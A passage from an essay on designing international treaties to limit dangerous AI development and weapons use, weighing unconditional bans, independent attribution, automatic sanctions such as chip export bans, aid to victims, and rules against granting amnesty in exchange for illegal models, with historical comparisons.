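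Cheaper training would help weak states under a limit on use, but it would undermine any cap on development, because countries could build AI with dangerous abilities without crossing the threshold. A limit on development therefore has to stop training from getting cheaper, which is why the superintelligence draft bans research into more efficient training.

### Design choices and what they cost

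An unconditional ban would bind its members even against an enemy that had not joined or had broken the ban itself. It would therefore protect non-members, and it would still apply whichever other countries entered a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. But a victim could not retaliate in kind, even though cheap AI might have given it the means. It would have to depend on other governments, as China did. Strong states may also refuse to join. Russia reportedly would not accept even the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" in November, so a strict ban might gain few of the members that matter most.

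Independent attribution would mean that a standing body could investigate a suspected breach without the suspect's consent, name the culprit and hear complaints from non-members. For autonomous weapons, armies would also have to keep records of who approved each strike, because otherwise the body might have nothing to inspect. Armies would resist opening those records, which could reveal how their weapons work and how to defeat them. Small states would also have to accept intrusive inspections, possibly by people who also reported to a foreign intelligence service. Investigations can be slow too. The inquiry into a single helicopter attack in Syria took nine years, and a victim may need an answer within days.

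Members could agree in advance on how they would respond once that body had named an offender. The superintelligence draft lets the Council "call for sanctions", which leaves governments nearly as free to do nothing as they were in 1938. A fixed, moderate penalty, such as a one-year ban on selling AI chips to the offender, would be more credible. Such a ban could hurt, because most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan. But Taiwan would then lose much of the trade and face the offender's anger, so the other members would need to compensate and protect it. An automatic penalty would also punish an innocent country if the investigators made a mistake, and false accusations can be elaborate, as the germ warfare charges of 1952 were.

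Members could also promise a victim practical help, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do. They could provide computing, software repairs and experts, which would be much cheaper than sanctions and less likely to provoke the attacker. But attackers can also use a defender's tools for finding weaknesses in software, so donors might hold back the best ones.

A rule against trading amnesty for forbidden results would require the enforcers to destroy an illegal model and its training records under joint supervision, and to leave the people in charge open to prosecution. This would remove the incentive the United States had in 1947 to make such a trade. But governments would lose information that might help them defend against similar models, and fewer offenders would confess. Without some assurance, Ishii's senior colleagues might have told the Americans much less. The treaty could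 reduce this problem by protecting employees who report a breach, as the superintelligence draft does, while refusing any bargain to the leaders who ordered it. Joint supervision would still be difficult because it is hard to prove that no copy remains. A government that secretly kept the model while the others deleted theirs would gain an advantage over them.
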